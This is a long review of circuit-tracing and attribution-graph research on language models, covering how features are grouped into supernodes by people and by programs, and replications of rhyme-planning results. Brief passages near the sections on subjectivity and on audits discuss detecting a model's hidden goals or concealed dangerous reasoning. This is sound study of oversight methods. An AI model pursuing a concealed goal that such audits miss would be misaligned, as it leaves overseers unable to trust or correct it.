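Ameisen and colleagues reported both results and warned readers to take such "numerology" with a grain of salt. The results still fit the two-path explanation, because both wrong answers are in the nineties and only the last digit has changed. But they contradict the idea that the remaining digit adds to itself, which there was little reason to expect anyway, since reversing a feature is different from removing it. If the researchers had run only the first experiment, its memorable result would have seemed to confirm a wrong detail.

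Lindsey and colleagues also found that the "_6 + _9" feature is active in citations of academic journals, where the model can work out the year from the volume number. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the calculation is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the "_6 + _9" features with "_9 + _9" features, the model's answer changed to 1998. The label specifies the new last digit, so this result supports it better than the 98 does.

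### Subjects without a complete check

Most subjects have no equivalent of the 10,000 sums for checking labels. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much worse their labelling must be for "dozens of gradations of refusal features". A mistake like the one with "sum ends in 5" could easily occur with these features. A person might label a feature "harmful request" because refusals often follow it, when it responds to any mention of weapons.

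A history question about weapons would distinguish between these two labels, just as 17 + 28 does for the two addition labels. Users can write such test prompts for the features that matter most in their diagrams. But they can test only the alternatives they think of, whereas the plots revealed mistakes the researchers had not suspected.

Machine labels have a similar weakness. When Patel and colleagues applied their program to arithmetic, its supernode labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. This suggests that the problem lies partly in the evidence, not only in the person reading it. A broad label in a diagram about refusals or unknown names may well be roughly right, but distinguishing several similar features in such a diagram requires more support than example texts can give.

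### Does the subjectivity matter?

Many researchers accept the subjectivity because they use the graphs to generate hypotheses. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues compare this approach to the cataloguing of finch beaks that inspired the theory of evolution. A researcher first looks at the data with few assumptions, then tests the resulting idea with more targeted experiments. If the idea makes predictions that could fail, it matters less whether another person would have grouped the features the same way.

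Patel and colleagues take this view too, and give the rhyming poem as an example. The graph and steering experiments provided evidence of planning, which other researchers then studied in dedicated projects. The poem is also good evidence against the suspicion that people only find what they expect, because Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise the rhyme at the end of the line, but found a plan at the line break.

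This defence is strongest when the later tests do not depend on the original judgements. In practice, researchers usually intervene on the same groups they made from the graph, so their subjective choices affect the test as well as the hypothesis. Such a test can show that six "Texas" features affect the answer, but it can't show that the seventh belonged outside the group.

A readable diagram may also persuade people of more than the evidence supports. A diagram with a few named boxes is much easier to remember than a graph with hundreds of nodes, and the model's description of carrying the 1 had the same appeal. But the diagram does not show how many features the annotator left out, and a reader cannot tell from an arrow alone whether anyone tested it. Anthropic's researchers explain the limits of their diagrams frankly and at length in the text, but someone who sees only the diagram will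 miss those warnings.

Researchers could measure the person's contribution by asking people to draw the diagram before they see the graph. For the Dallas prompt, many would probably draw a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, because the question implies those steps. The graph would still add evidence that the model takes those steps, but it would reveal less that people hadn't already guessed. Few people would guess the paths the model uses for 36 + 59.

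Lindsey and colleagues believe that their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed in advance. They call this judgement subjective, since they did not preregister hypotheses or make a blinded comparison. *The Circuits Research Landscape* lists a similar open question, whether language models can simply guess the high-level causal graph of a task.

Subjectivity seems tolerable when researchers use a graph to form an idea that they can easily test and discard if it fails. It is a more serious problem when people rely on a graph to rule something out, such as a hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would be very likely to miss important safety-relevant computation, so failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. Human choices add to this risk because an annotator may leave out a weak or unfamiliar path that turns out to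 be important.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* proposes measuring how long researchers take to explain a new behaviour correctly, and comparing tools on that basis. It also suggests testing the tools on models that researchers have given secret knowledge. The right answer would then be known in advance, as it was for addition, so a diagram could be judged by whether it led people to that answer rather than by how persuasive it was.

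## Do the explanations hold up when other researchers test them?

Researchers have paid particular attention to one of Anthropic's case studies, the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. At least six papers from August 2025 to September 2026 report related experiments on open models. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the original experiment, because neither the model nor its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is public. The follow-ups can therefore show how common the mechanism is, but not whether Anthropic described Haiku correctly.

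### What Anthropic found

The couplet began with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku ended it with "a starving rabbit." In the attribution graph, features at the word "it" detect the sound of the rhyme and activate the features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.

Steering supported this explanation and worked only when applied at the line break. With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the earlier wording changed as well as the last word. One published example of a "rabbit" injection ends with "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

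The researchers found planned words in only about half of their poems. Their explanation for the carrot couplet combines several claims, any of which could be false in another model:

- Information about the coming rhyme is present at the line break.
- The model uses that information to choose the rhyme.
- The information is about particular words, not only a sound.
- The model also uses it to choose the words that lead up to the rhyme.

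### Do other models use the line break?

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the first two claims separately, without transcoders, on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. To find out what information was present, they trained linear probes (simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state) to predict the word that would end the second line.

In the largest model of each family, the probes were clearly more accurate at the line break than at the next word. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Large models therefore tend to contain information about the rhyme at the line break.

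Ma and Rui tested whether the models used it with pairs of prompts that differed only in the rhyme word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the internal state at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the share of lines that took the new rhyme when the researchers copied the state at every layer.

| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
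|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. The other models seem to look back at the rhyme word itself when they need it. Each figure comes from just five pairs of prompts, but the difference is far too large for the small sample to explain. Ma and Rui got the same pattern with a second method that used much more data.

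In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. An ordinary attribution graph would not show why those heads attended to the rhyme word.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged each model's internal states over many lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the state at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. At the line break, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

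Two independent teams found that Gemma 3 27B uses the line break much as Haiku appears to. This is good evidence that the mechanism is real and not a product of Anthropic's transcoder. Their results are also evidence that the mechanism is uncommon. Size alone can't explain which models have it, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama lacks it and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma has it.

Both teams mainly measured whether the line ended with the right sound. Their results support the claim that some models prepare a rhyme at the line break, but provide much less evidence that a model represents "rabbit" and "habit" as specific candidates. The evidence for that still comes mostly from Anthropic's own work.

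### A replication that turned out to be different

The first attempt to repeat the steering experiment with public CLTs seemed to succeed. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, gave Gemma 2 2B a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. He suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and injected a feature for "around", at one token position at a time. The probability of "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 46% when he intervened at one position and stayed flat when he intervened at any other. A chart of this result looks much like Anthropic's.

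But the effective position in Haiku was the line break, several words before the rhyme, while in Gemma it was the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme. At the last token, a feature that promotes "around" can raise that word's logit without any planning. In July 2026, Jacopin added a correction to the paper, accepting that the result reproduces the single effective position but not its location.

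*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) then investigated the difference with four small models and six CLTs. Random features also had their largest effects at the last token, so one would expect a spike there from almost any feature. The size of the spike was still informative, because on Gemma no random feature raised the probability of the word it most promoted above 4 in a million, compared with 48% for "around".

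He also let the models write the whole last line and steered at the line break before it, as Anthropic had done. On Gemma 2 2B, this made "around" the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples but hardly changed the rhyme at the end. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out," which still rhymes with the "about" of the original poem.

The scoring in this experiment almost gave a misleading sign of success, because many of the steered lines contained the injected word "around" itself. With those lines included, the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme group rose from 21 to 38 out of 720 after steering. When Jacopin counted only lines without that word, the number fell from 17 to zero. He chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but the conclusion was the same under all six ways of counting that he tried. Any steering experiment that injects a word and then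 looks for it, or for its rhymes, in the output could have the same problem.

Jacopin chose features by the words they promote and did not trace them back through an attribution graph. This method favours "say X" features and might miss features that represent a plan. He therefore ran a test that did not rely on features, replacing the entire state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, which was not a statistically significant difference. The two states differed, so the model had some information about the rhyme word at the line break but apparently did not use it to rhyme. Ma and Rui found the same in most larger models.

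The last test covered only Gemma 2 2B, and none of Jacopin's models had more than 2.6 billion parameters. He concludes that he did not recover the mechanism in small models, but he does not claim that it doesn't exist.

### Do models choose earlier words to fit the rhyme?

Several researchers count preparing a rhyme early as planning only if the rhyme also affects the words leading up to it. A model could prepare the rhyme and still write those words without using it.

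Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, defined planning strictly. A feature must promote a later word, and suppressing it must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the output. They gave Anthropic's carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met the definition. The features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word, where they combined with features for its sound and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation.

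The same model did meet their definition of planning on some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which requires the index "1" near the end of the line. A feature promoting "1" was active several tokens earlier, and suppressing it made the model close the bracket without the index. This case is less convincing than a rhyme, because "1" is common in code and a feature that promotes it could have other roles. Still, it shows that a model that improvises on one task can plan on another.

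*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* is the closest follow-up in method, because it uses attribution graphs made with the circuit-tracer library. Michael Hanna helped write that library, and his co-author Emmanuel Ameisen was one of the original Anthropic researchers. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

On a simple task, their results resembled the Haiku finding. The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose between "a" and "an". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly over 80% of the time, while the smallest models always wrote "a". The graphs contained "accountant" features that were active before the article. Switching off such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five on prompts the model had got wrong made it more likely. Multiplying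 random features did not help.

On couplets, the graphs showed a different mechanism from the planning found in Haiku. The larger Qwen models wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry directed attention back to the first line and retrieved the rhyme sound. It is reassuring that the researchers did not simply find planning again with the same method, since they knew the Haiku result well and one of them had helped produce it.

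They then tested whether the words in between prepared for the rhyme. When they steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. They then removed the last word of the second line and had the model fill it in again. With steering still on, the model produced the new rhyme equally often after its original line and after the line it had written under steering. The steered wording therefore did little to prepare for the new rhyme.

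Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They deleted the first line and had the model supply the last word of the second line from the rest of that line. In all 23 models, that word came from the right rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

The results probably conflict less than they seem to. In the test by Maar and colleagues, only the wording of the second line could suggest a rhyme, so even a small contribution from it would show up. In the Qwen test, the model could still attend to the first line, which may have hidden a small contribution.

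The adaptation may also be limited to the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information, but they usually matter only towards the end of the line. A minority of the Qwen graphs had features that prepared a short phrase such as "in the night". Both results suggest that open models can lead into a rhyme over a few words, which is less than composing a whole line around "rabbit".

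### Small open models and other languages

In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues report that several other groups reproduced many of Anthropic's original findings with their own software. The graphs were generally sensible, but they had missing pieces and some components that nobody could interpret. The behaviours were often less "exciting" than in Haiku because the models were smaller.

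On Gemma-2 2B, Hanna and colleagues reproduced the swap from Texas to California and switched the Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan to English. In the original language experiment on Haiku, Anthropic's researchers replaced one language's features with another's, and the model gave the right antonym in the new language.

Both language experiments support the idea that a model can represent language and meaning separately, but the Gemma version is a weaker test. The researchers removed Spanish without adding English, and the model may default to English, as Anthropic's graphs suggest Haiku does. Replacing the Spanish features with French ones would show whether Gemma's language features can select a language as well as switch one off.

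### Checking against a known circuit

Researchers have no correct answer to compare a graph of rhyme or language with. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* avoids this problem by studying a task that researchers had already partly explained. GPT-2 Small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that certain neurons work together to suppress earlier years and promote later ones.

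Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, computed a graph for this one prompt and examined the features with the strongest links to the likely answers. To see what each feature did more generally, the researchers varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and measured how strongly the feature promoted every possible end year.

The most influential group promotes larger numbers, as the earlier work would predict, but the individual features often behave differently from the neurons. One of the strongest promotes years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 as the end year even when the war began in 1790. Another affects the answer only when the starting year is 11, so it looks more like an entry in a lookup table. The neurons respond to the starting year more regularly.

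Some features had no clear counterpart in the earlier circuit. One promotes even numbers after odd starting years. In ordinary text it activates before the second half of a contrast, such as on "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposition in general. Another influential feature promotes small numbers, which is wrong for this task.

There are at least two possible reasons for the differences. The CLT may divide the computation in its own way, as one did in the toy network Lange and colleagues studied. Or using a single prompt may have picked out features that matter for 1711 but not for other years, whereas the 2023 study combined many prompts. Goodfire thinks combining prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The comparison used the features' direct contributions to the answer, not interventions, so it can't show which description better predicts GPT-2's behavior.

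Even here, the example texts were sometimes a poor guide to what a feature does in the task. The feature that affects the answer only for a starting year of 11 is active before various numbers under 30 in ordinary text. Someone who labelled it from those texts would probably call it "small numbers" and miss how specific its role is in this task.

### Image models and audits

The work on the image generator FLUX.1 shows that the basic method also applies beyond language models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies it to models that take both pictures and text, but human experts still derive the final circuit. The computation seems to transfer to new kinds of model more easily than the interpretation does.

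Auditing a model for dangerous behaviour is a harder use, because an auditor often has no obvious token to trace. A model with a hidden goal might give slightly biased advice over several paragraphs, with no single word that shows the goal. Still, Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that their methods could sometimes reveal concerning reasoning that was not clear from a model's answers.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests a way around this. The auditor would find a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to a general action, such as refusing or making a certain suggestion, and then trace back from that direction instead of from a word. Little work does this, and the auditor would need to be confident that the direction represents the action.

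The rhyme studies also give auditors a reason to be cautious about assuming that models in the same family work the same way. Gemma-3-27B used the line break, but the smaller Gemma-3-12B did not.

### Repeating a finding or repeating a grouping

Almost all of this work repeats a finding without repeating the human judgements that first led to it. Neither Ma and Rui nor Maar and colleagues needed supernodes, because both teams changed the model's whole internal state at one position. Their results make the line-break claim more credible however Anthropic's researchers grouped their features, but they provide no evidence about whether another person would have put the same features in the "rabbit" group. Goodfire did not group features and chose by hand which ones to discuss.

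The best evidence about feature selection comes from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. For the "accountant" task, the researchers wrote a rule for finding planning features. A feature had to be active at the last word of the prompt, and it had to either promote the planned word or have that word in at least five of its ten top example texts. The rule found features similar to those they had picked by hand. This is encouraging, but the same people picked the features and wrote the rule, and matching a single word is easier than forming a group such as "say a capital".

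Rhyme features were harder to define by rule. Qwen-3 represents a rhyme such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and the example texts for these features contain many different spellings. Most of the features the rule picked out were real rhyme features, but it missed a fair number. The published diagram combines vowel and consonant features in one "rhymes with -ayed" group, which is easy to read but hides a division that could help explain why the models often match the vowel and miss the consonant.

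Small differences in which features researchers select can greatly change an intervention's effect. In one of Jacopin's experiments on Qwen3-0.6B, injecting one feature for a target word raised the word's probability to 3.5 times its baseline, while injecting a different feature for the same word raised it to 33,860 times, though still below 1%. The best steering strength also varied from 1 to 25 across his combinations of model and CLT. According to Jacopin, Anthropic did not publish a strength for its rhyme experiment. Another team with access to Haiku would have to find one by trial, so it might get a different result even with the same feature groups.

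The Haiku graphs are public, so researchers can compare how different people group the features without that access. The carrot couplet would be a good case to use, ideally with people who have not seen Anthropic's "rabbit" group.

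## Can a program do the grouping?

Anthropic's researchers tried to automate the grouping but went back to doing it by hand. Three later methods do produce labelled supernodes without a person sorting the features, each using different evidence. Probe prompting groups features by how they respond to a few test prompts. *ADAG* groups neurons by which words activate them and which answers they promote. Patel and colleagues give a language model a short description of every feature and have it sort the descriptions.

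All three methods find a group for Texas on the Dallas question. On addition, the results differ much more.

### Responses to test prompts

Birardi and Paulo first posted their paper on probe prompting in November 2025 and have since revised it as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. Their program keeps the features that account for 95% of a graph's influence, usually 200 to 700 of them. A language model then lists the concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them. For a question about the state containing Wilmington, the probes include "A state in the United States is Delaware" and "The capital city of Delaware is Dover". The program runs the probes through Gemma-2 2B and records where each feature is most active.

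It then gives each feature a role by applying these rules in order, of which the first match wins:

| Role | Rule (slightly simplified) |
|---|---|
| Word detector | Peaks on the same token in at least 80% of probes |
| "Say X" | Nearly always peaks on a function word such as "is", and is in layer 7 or later |
| Relationship | Is active across much of the probe, with no sharp peak |
| Concept | Peaks mostly on content words, or is in layers 0 to 3 |

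The program also uses the probes to name features. It names a concept feature after the content word that activates it most, and a "say X" feature after a content word near where it peaks, usually the next one. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The program leaves out any feature whose role or name holds in fewer than 60% of the probes.

This suits features with several meanings, because the probes show which meaning matters for the question. But the names depend on the wording of the probes. One feature in layer 11 was strongly active on "by" in "The company that makes Oracle Database was founded by" and weakly active on "is" in three probes. The word "founder" appears later in two of those probes, and the program named the feature "Say (founder)".

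The names can also be too specific. When Birardi and Paulo compared the graphs for Dallas and Oakland, they found 15 features that the program had named "Say (Austin)" in one and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other. They consider the renaming appropriate because the answer changed. But a feature that is active before both answers can't be specific to Austin, and "say a capital" would probably describe it better.

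Across all pairs of US-state graphs, 76.6% of shared features stayed in the same group, 16.2% moved to a counterpart like this, and 7.3% moved to an unrelated group. For graphs about books, 39.7% moved to an unrelated group, which the researchers attribute mainly to trouble matching literary names.

Making and grouping one graph takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single GPU, compared with one to two hours for a trained person.

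### Causes and effects

*ADAG* groups the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without using example texts, and its grouping step would also work with transcoder features. For each neuron on each prompt, the program computes two lists of numbers. One gives the share of the neuron's activation that comes from each word of the prompt, and the other gives the amount the neuron adds to the logit of each candidate answer.

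Two neurons belong together if both lists are similar. Let a be the cosine similarity of their input lists and c that of their output lists. The program sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

s = 2ac / (a + c)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas" (a = 0.9) but promote mostly different answers (c = 0.1). The ordinary average of a and c would be 0.5, which would suggest moderate similarity, but s is only 0.18. If one neuron suppresses the answers that the other promotes, c is negative and counts as zero, so s is also zero. The measure therefore separates neurons that have the same trigger but opposite effects, which Anthropic's researchers also tried to do by hand.

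The program averages s over all the prompts on which both neurons appear. If two neurons never appear together, their similarity is zero, even if they do the same job on different prompts. Narrow features, such as those that each promote "during" in a different context, could therefore end up in separate groups unless other features link them. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) instead looks for features that often appear in the same supernode across many circuits.

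Spectral clustering, a standard method, then treats the similarities as a network and divides it into clusters whose members are strongly linked. The researchers choose the number of clusters, and they used 64 for questions about state capitals. Language models describe what activates each cluster and what it promotes, and another model condenses the two descriptions into a label.

Nobody had defined a good supernode precisely before, so the researchers proposed three criteria:

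- Its members should play similar roles. The silhouette score measures this by checking whether units are closer to their own cluster than to the next one, with 1 as the best value.
- The clusters should not differ too much in size, because one enormous cluster would make the diagram useless.
- Its members should not have opposite effects on the answers.

They compared several ways of making 64 clusters:

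| Method | Silhouette | Variation in size | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean (the one they chose) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| Ordinary mean, with a simpler form of spectral clustering | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| K-means, a common clustering method, on the raw lists | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |

The third method has the best silhouette score but very uneven clusters, so choosing by that score alone would have given a worse diagram. Even the chosen method's silhouette score is low, at 0.19, which means many neurons lie near the boundary between clusters. A person would probably find these neurons hard to place too.

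### Descriptions sorted by a language model

Patel and colleagues use the simplest method. GPT-5 mini, a small and inexpensive model, writes a description of each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses most. It then sorts the descriptions in three passes. The first forms groups from the 50 most influential features, the second assigns the rest to groups, 50 at a time, and the third merges, drops and corrects groups.

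The method costs about $0.05 to $0.60 per graph. It needs no extra runs of the model under study, and anyone can change it by editing the instructions.

The sorting model receives the prompt and the three most likely next tokens in every pass, but not a feature's layer, its token position or any edges. One of its instructions is that a valid group "should feel connected to at least one other group", but without the edges it can only base this on meaning. Two features with similar descriptions can end up in one group even if one feeds the other or they have no connection in the graph.

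The method grouped only 21.6% of individual neurons on the capital-city prompts, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. The researchers suggest that many neurons do not represent a clean concept. *ADAG* puts every neuron in a cluster, even when a description would not help to place it.

### How do the groups compare with human ones?

The main comparison uses the 15 annotated graphs from the demonstration of Hanna and colleagues' library. Three of the prompts are about Michael Jordan's sport, in English, French and Spanish. Three are analogies such as "Mexico:peso :: Europe:", four are sentences such as "The keys on the cabinet", two ask for the next season, two are single-digit sums, and one is an acronym. The graphs therefore cover only about six kinds of task, all short.

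Patel and colleagues scored their own groups with the same two tests used on the human-made groups. Feature detection means finding the group's feature among ten, and text detection means finding the group's five passages among ten.

| Groups made by | Groups per graph | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.6 | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Program, 50 most influential features | 7.1 | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
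| Program, all features | 8.3 | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Guessing | – | – | 10% | 50% |

The program's lead in feature detection is less impressive than it looks, because the program sorted the features by their descriptions and the test measures whether a description fits the group. A person might have put two features together because they have similar edges, even if their descriptions differ. The program's and the person's groupings score almost the same on text detection, which uses the original passages.

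The wrong options, which were ungrouped features from the same graph, may explain part of the increase to 93.4%. A person who stops after grouping about 34 features leaves many others that would fit the groups, and the test counts those as wrong answers. When the program sorts all the features, fewer of these are left.

The scores did not depend much on which language model took the test. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, human groups again scored well below the program's full set in feature detection and about the same in text detection. But every test used descriptions written by the same small model, so a mistake in a description could affect both the grouping and the score.

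The two sets of diagrams usually show the same main step. On the Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan, both have a basketball group, and the program adds one for the Spanish language. On a French prompt asking for the season after spring, the program has a group called "say summer", while the human group covers seasons and times of year more broadly. The program's group name is more specific to the answer, but a reader can't tell from the name alone whether the features are that specific.

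The expert's descriptions in *ADAG* let us compare labels instead of groups, and there the language model did about as well or better. But its labels aren't fixed either. The same cluster is labeled "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one list of results and "Ohio Oklahoma" in another, and a second cluster is "western state capitals" in one and "Montana capitals" in the other. Some of the longer descriptions are partly nonsense, including one that begins with "mustacheardownloader", and a short label written by a second model can hide this.

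### Testing the groups on capital cities

Patel and colleagues' program found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 capital-city graphs. In one of the other three, the pruned graph had no features for the place, and the program did not create a group for it. This is slightly reassuring, since the sorting model could easily have filled in the missing step from the question.

Steering experiments supported the role of these groups. Switching them off made the correct capital less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely, including on questions the model had got wrong. The paper does not report a control with random features. This matters most for the switching-off result, because random changes can also suppress an answer.

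The clusters in *ADAG* had similar effects in Llama. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas". None of the other 23 clusters tested on this prompt brought "Austin" below 87%.

One result was less predictable. On a question whose answer is Atlanta, the model favoured "Georgia", but switching off a cluster labelled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" its top answer. The program had found a likely reason for a mistake, which is more useful than rediscovering the role of Texas.

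Qwen3-32B's diagram was cleaner than Llama's, even though Qwen3-32B has more neurons. Switching off either "Sacramento S-capitals" or "Austin Dallas capital" reduced "Austin" from nearly 100% to below 3%. The researchers describe the first cluster as a broad group for capitals, although its label does not make this clear.

Birardi and Paulo ran the largest set of tests, with about 45,000 interventions. Besides the swaps between US states, they covered three other kinds of question:

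| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book featuring a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Both columns give the share of pairs that reached the new answer after a search for good settings. In one success, replacing Holden Caulfield with Katniss Everdeen changed the author in the model's answer from J.D. Salinger to Suzanne Collins, and the model also named *The Hunger Games*. Painters were the hardest, partly because a first name such as "Claude" has many other uses.

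The scoring was fairly generous. A swap counted as a success if any longer word of the target answer appeared anywhere in the ten new tokens, or if the first token was part of the answer, such as "Mark" for Mark Zuckerberg. The researchers chose this rule after reading outputs that a stricter one had marked as failures and judging most of them correct. They scored the random features the same way, so the generous scoring doesn't explain the gap between the columns.

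In some of the failures, the groups had reasonable names that did not predict what their features would do. When the researchers tried to make the model answer for Kansas, it sometimes named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The "Kansas" group apparently represented cities in Kansas. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, the model wrote "Rift", the name of an Oculus product, instead of naming the company's founder.

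### The failure on addition

Capital cities are an easy test for any method that relies on words, because the intermediate step has a name and features for it respond to texts containing that name. A step in addition, such as looking up the last digit of 6 + 9, has no ordinary name and rarely appears explicitly in a text.

Patel and colleagues ran their program on about 200 sums with two- and three-digit numbers. It made 1,885 groups, and a language model classified only 12 of them as naming a step of arithmetic. About 65% named something on the surface of the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and 29% were groups for outputting a number. Others had names such as "year digits". Almost none were about carrying, rough size or looking up digits.

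The tracing method may have contributed to this. Gemma-2 2B writes its answer one digit at a time, and in both graphs shown, the traced output is only the first digit, "5" for 114 + 405 and "1" for 60 + 90. The last digits don't affect the first digit in either sum, so one wouldn't expect a last-digit lookup to be prominent. Features for the answer's approximate size should still matter, but the program's labels did not identify those either.

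*ADAG* did much better at describing addition. It traced all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100 in Llama and made 256 clusters. On 18 + 24, these included one for answers near 42 and one for even answers. Plots over all 10,000 additions confirm that the first is most active when the answer is around 40 or 140. The clusters resemble the rules of thumb that earlier researchers had found in this model.

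This success probably comes from comparing neurons on thousands of related prompts. Two neurons that respond to sums near 42 have similar patterns of causes and effects across the whole set, even if their example texts look like ordinary lists of numbers. But someone has to supply the prompts, and tracing them took about six hours on four powerful GPUs. For many questions, such as why a model refused one particular request, it is hard to say what the set should contain.

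Steering did not confirm the clusters for addition as it had for capitals. The model's top answer for 18 + 24 remained 42 when any one cluster was switched off or doubled, perhaps because several clusters do overlapping work. Changing several related clusters at once would be a better test. Until someone does that, the clusters describe well when neurons matter, but it is much less certain that they explain how the model adds.

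### Do good scores mean good groups?

The addition groups that Patel and colleagues found uninformative scored well, with 87% in feature detection and 70% in text detection. A group for the digit 4 is easy to describe, and its members are easy to recognise. The researchers conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

A coherent group can still be the wrong unit. A single "numbers" group, for example, would have hidden the two paths in 36 + 59. Features whose examples look unrelated may also form a useful group if they do the same thing on a given prompt, but that group would do badly on both detection tests.

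Two other scores, completeness and replacement, depend on which nodes a user has pinned, so moving a feature from one group to another doesn't change them. Subgraphs from probe prompting average 0.89 for completeness and 0.69 for replacement over 82 graphs. These are good scores, but they would be the same if someone grouped the pinned features at random.

The silhouette score in *ADAG* does change with the grouping, but it uses the same lists of causes and effects that the program used to form the clusters. It can show that the clustering worked well on those lists, but not that the lists were the right basis for clustering.

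Swaps are a harder test, because the groups have to change what the model does. Birardi and Paulo came close to testing the grouping itself with a control that shuffled the labels on the 22 features of the hand-made Dallas subgraph. With the correct labels, 38 of the 49 swaps to "Austin" worked, but none did after the shuffle. It evidently matters which features a person calls "Texas" and which "capital", at least when the labels decide what gets changed.

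An accident in the same study supports this. The 200 most influential features at first seemed to do as well as the program's groups, succeeding from 82% of the starting states. But those features still had the program's labels, which the test used to try different subsets. When the researchers removed the labels and changed all 200 features together, the figure fell to 2%, so most of the apparent success of ranking by influence had come from the groups.

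The hand-made groups also required changing fewer features, an average of 4 per attempt compared with 96.5 for the program's groups, and they usually worked at a lower strength. The program reached about as many states, but the person picked features that were individually more effective. This suggests that many features in the program's groups are related to the topic but contribute little to the answer.

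None of these tests shows where a group should end. Splitting a group in half and steering with each half separately would test this directly. If the halves of a "Texas" group had the same effects on several questions, it would make sense to treat them as one unit. If one half changed the capital and the other changed only the name of the state, the group should probably be split in two.

### Could a program test its own groups?

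People revise their groups as they learn more about a graph, but these three programs do not use the results of interventions to correct theirs. For example, when the "Kansas" group led to Hutchinson, the procedure had no step for dividing the group.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested a procedure with this kind of feedback. They used 84 small transformers, trained so that the role of each important component was known in advance. A language model examined one component at a time, proposed a role for it, and wrote and ran code to test the proposal. If the test contradicted the proposal, the model made another.

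Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model at assigning components to five broad roles, getting 79% right. Always choosing the most common role would have given 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at working out the overall task, with 83%. The models' written explanations of individual components were weaker, and no model averaged more than 0.59 out of 1.

The stronger models usually began with a reasonable idea and went wrong while testing it. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may well have fewer problems of this kind. However, the circuits had only about two components each, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model could do the same work on a graph with hundreds of features.

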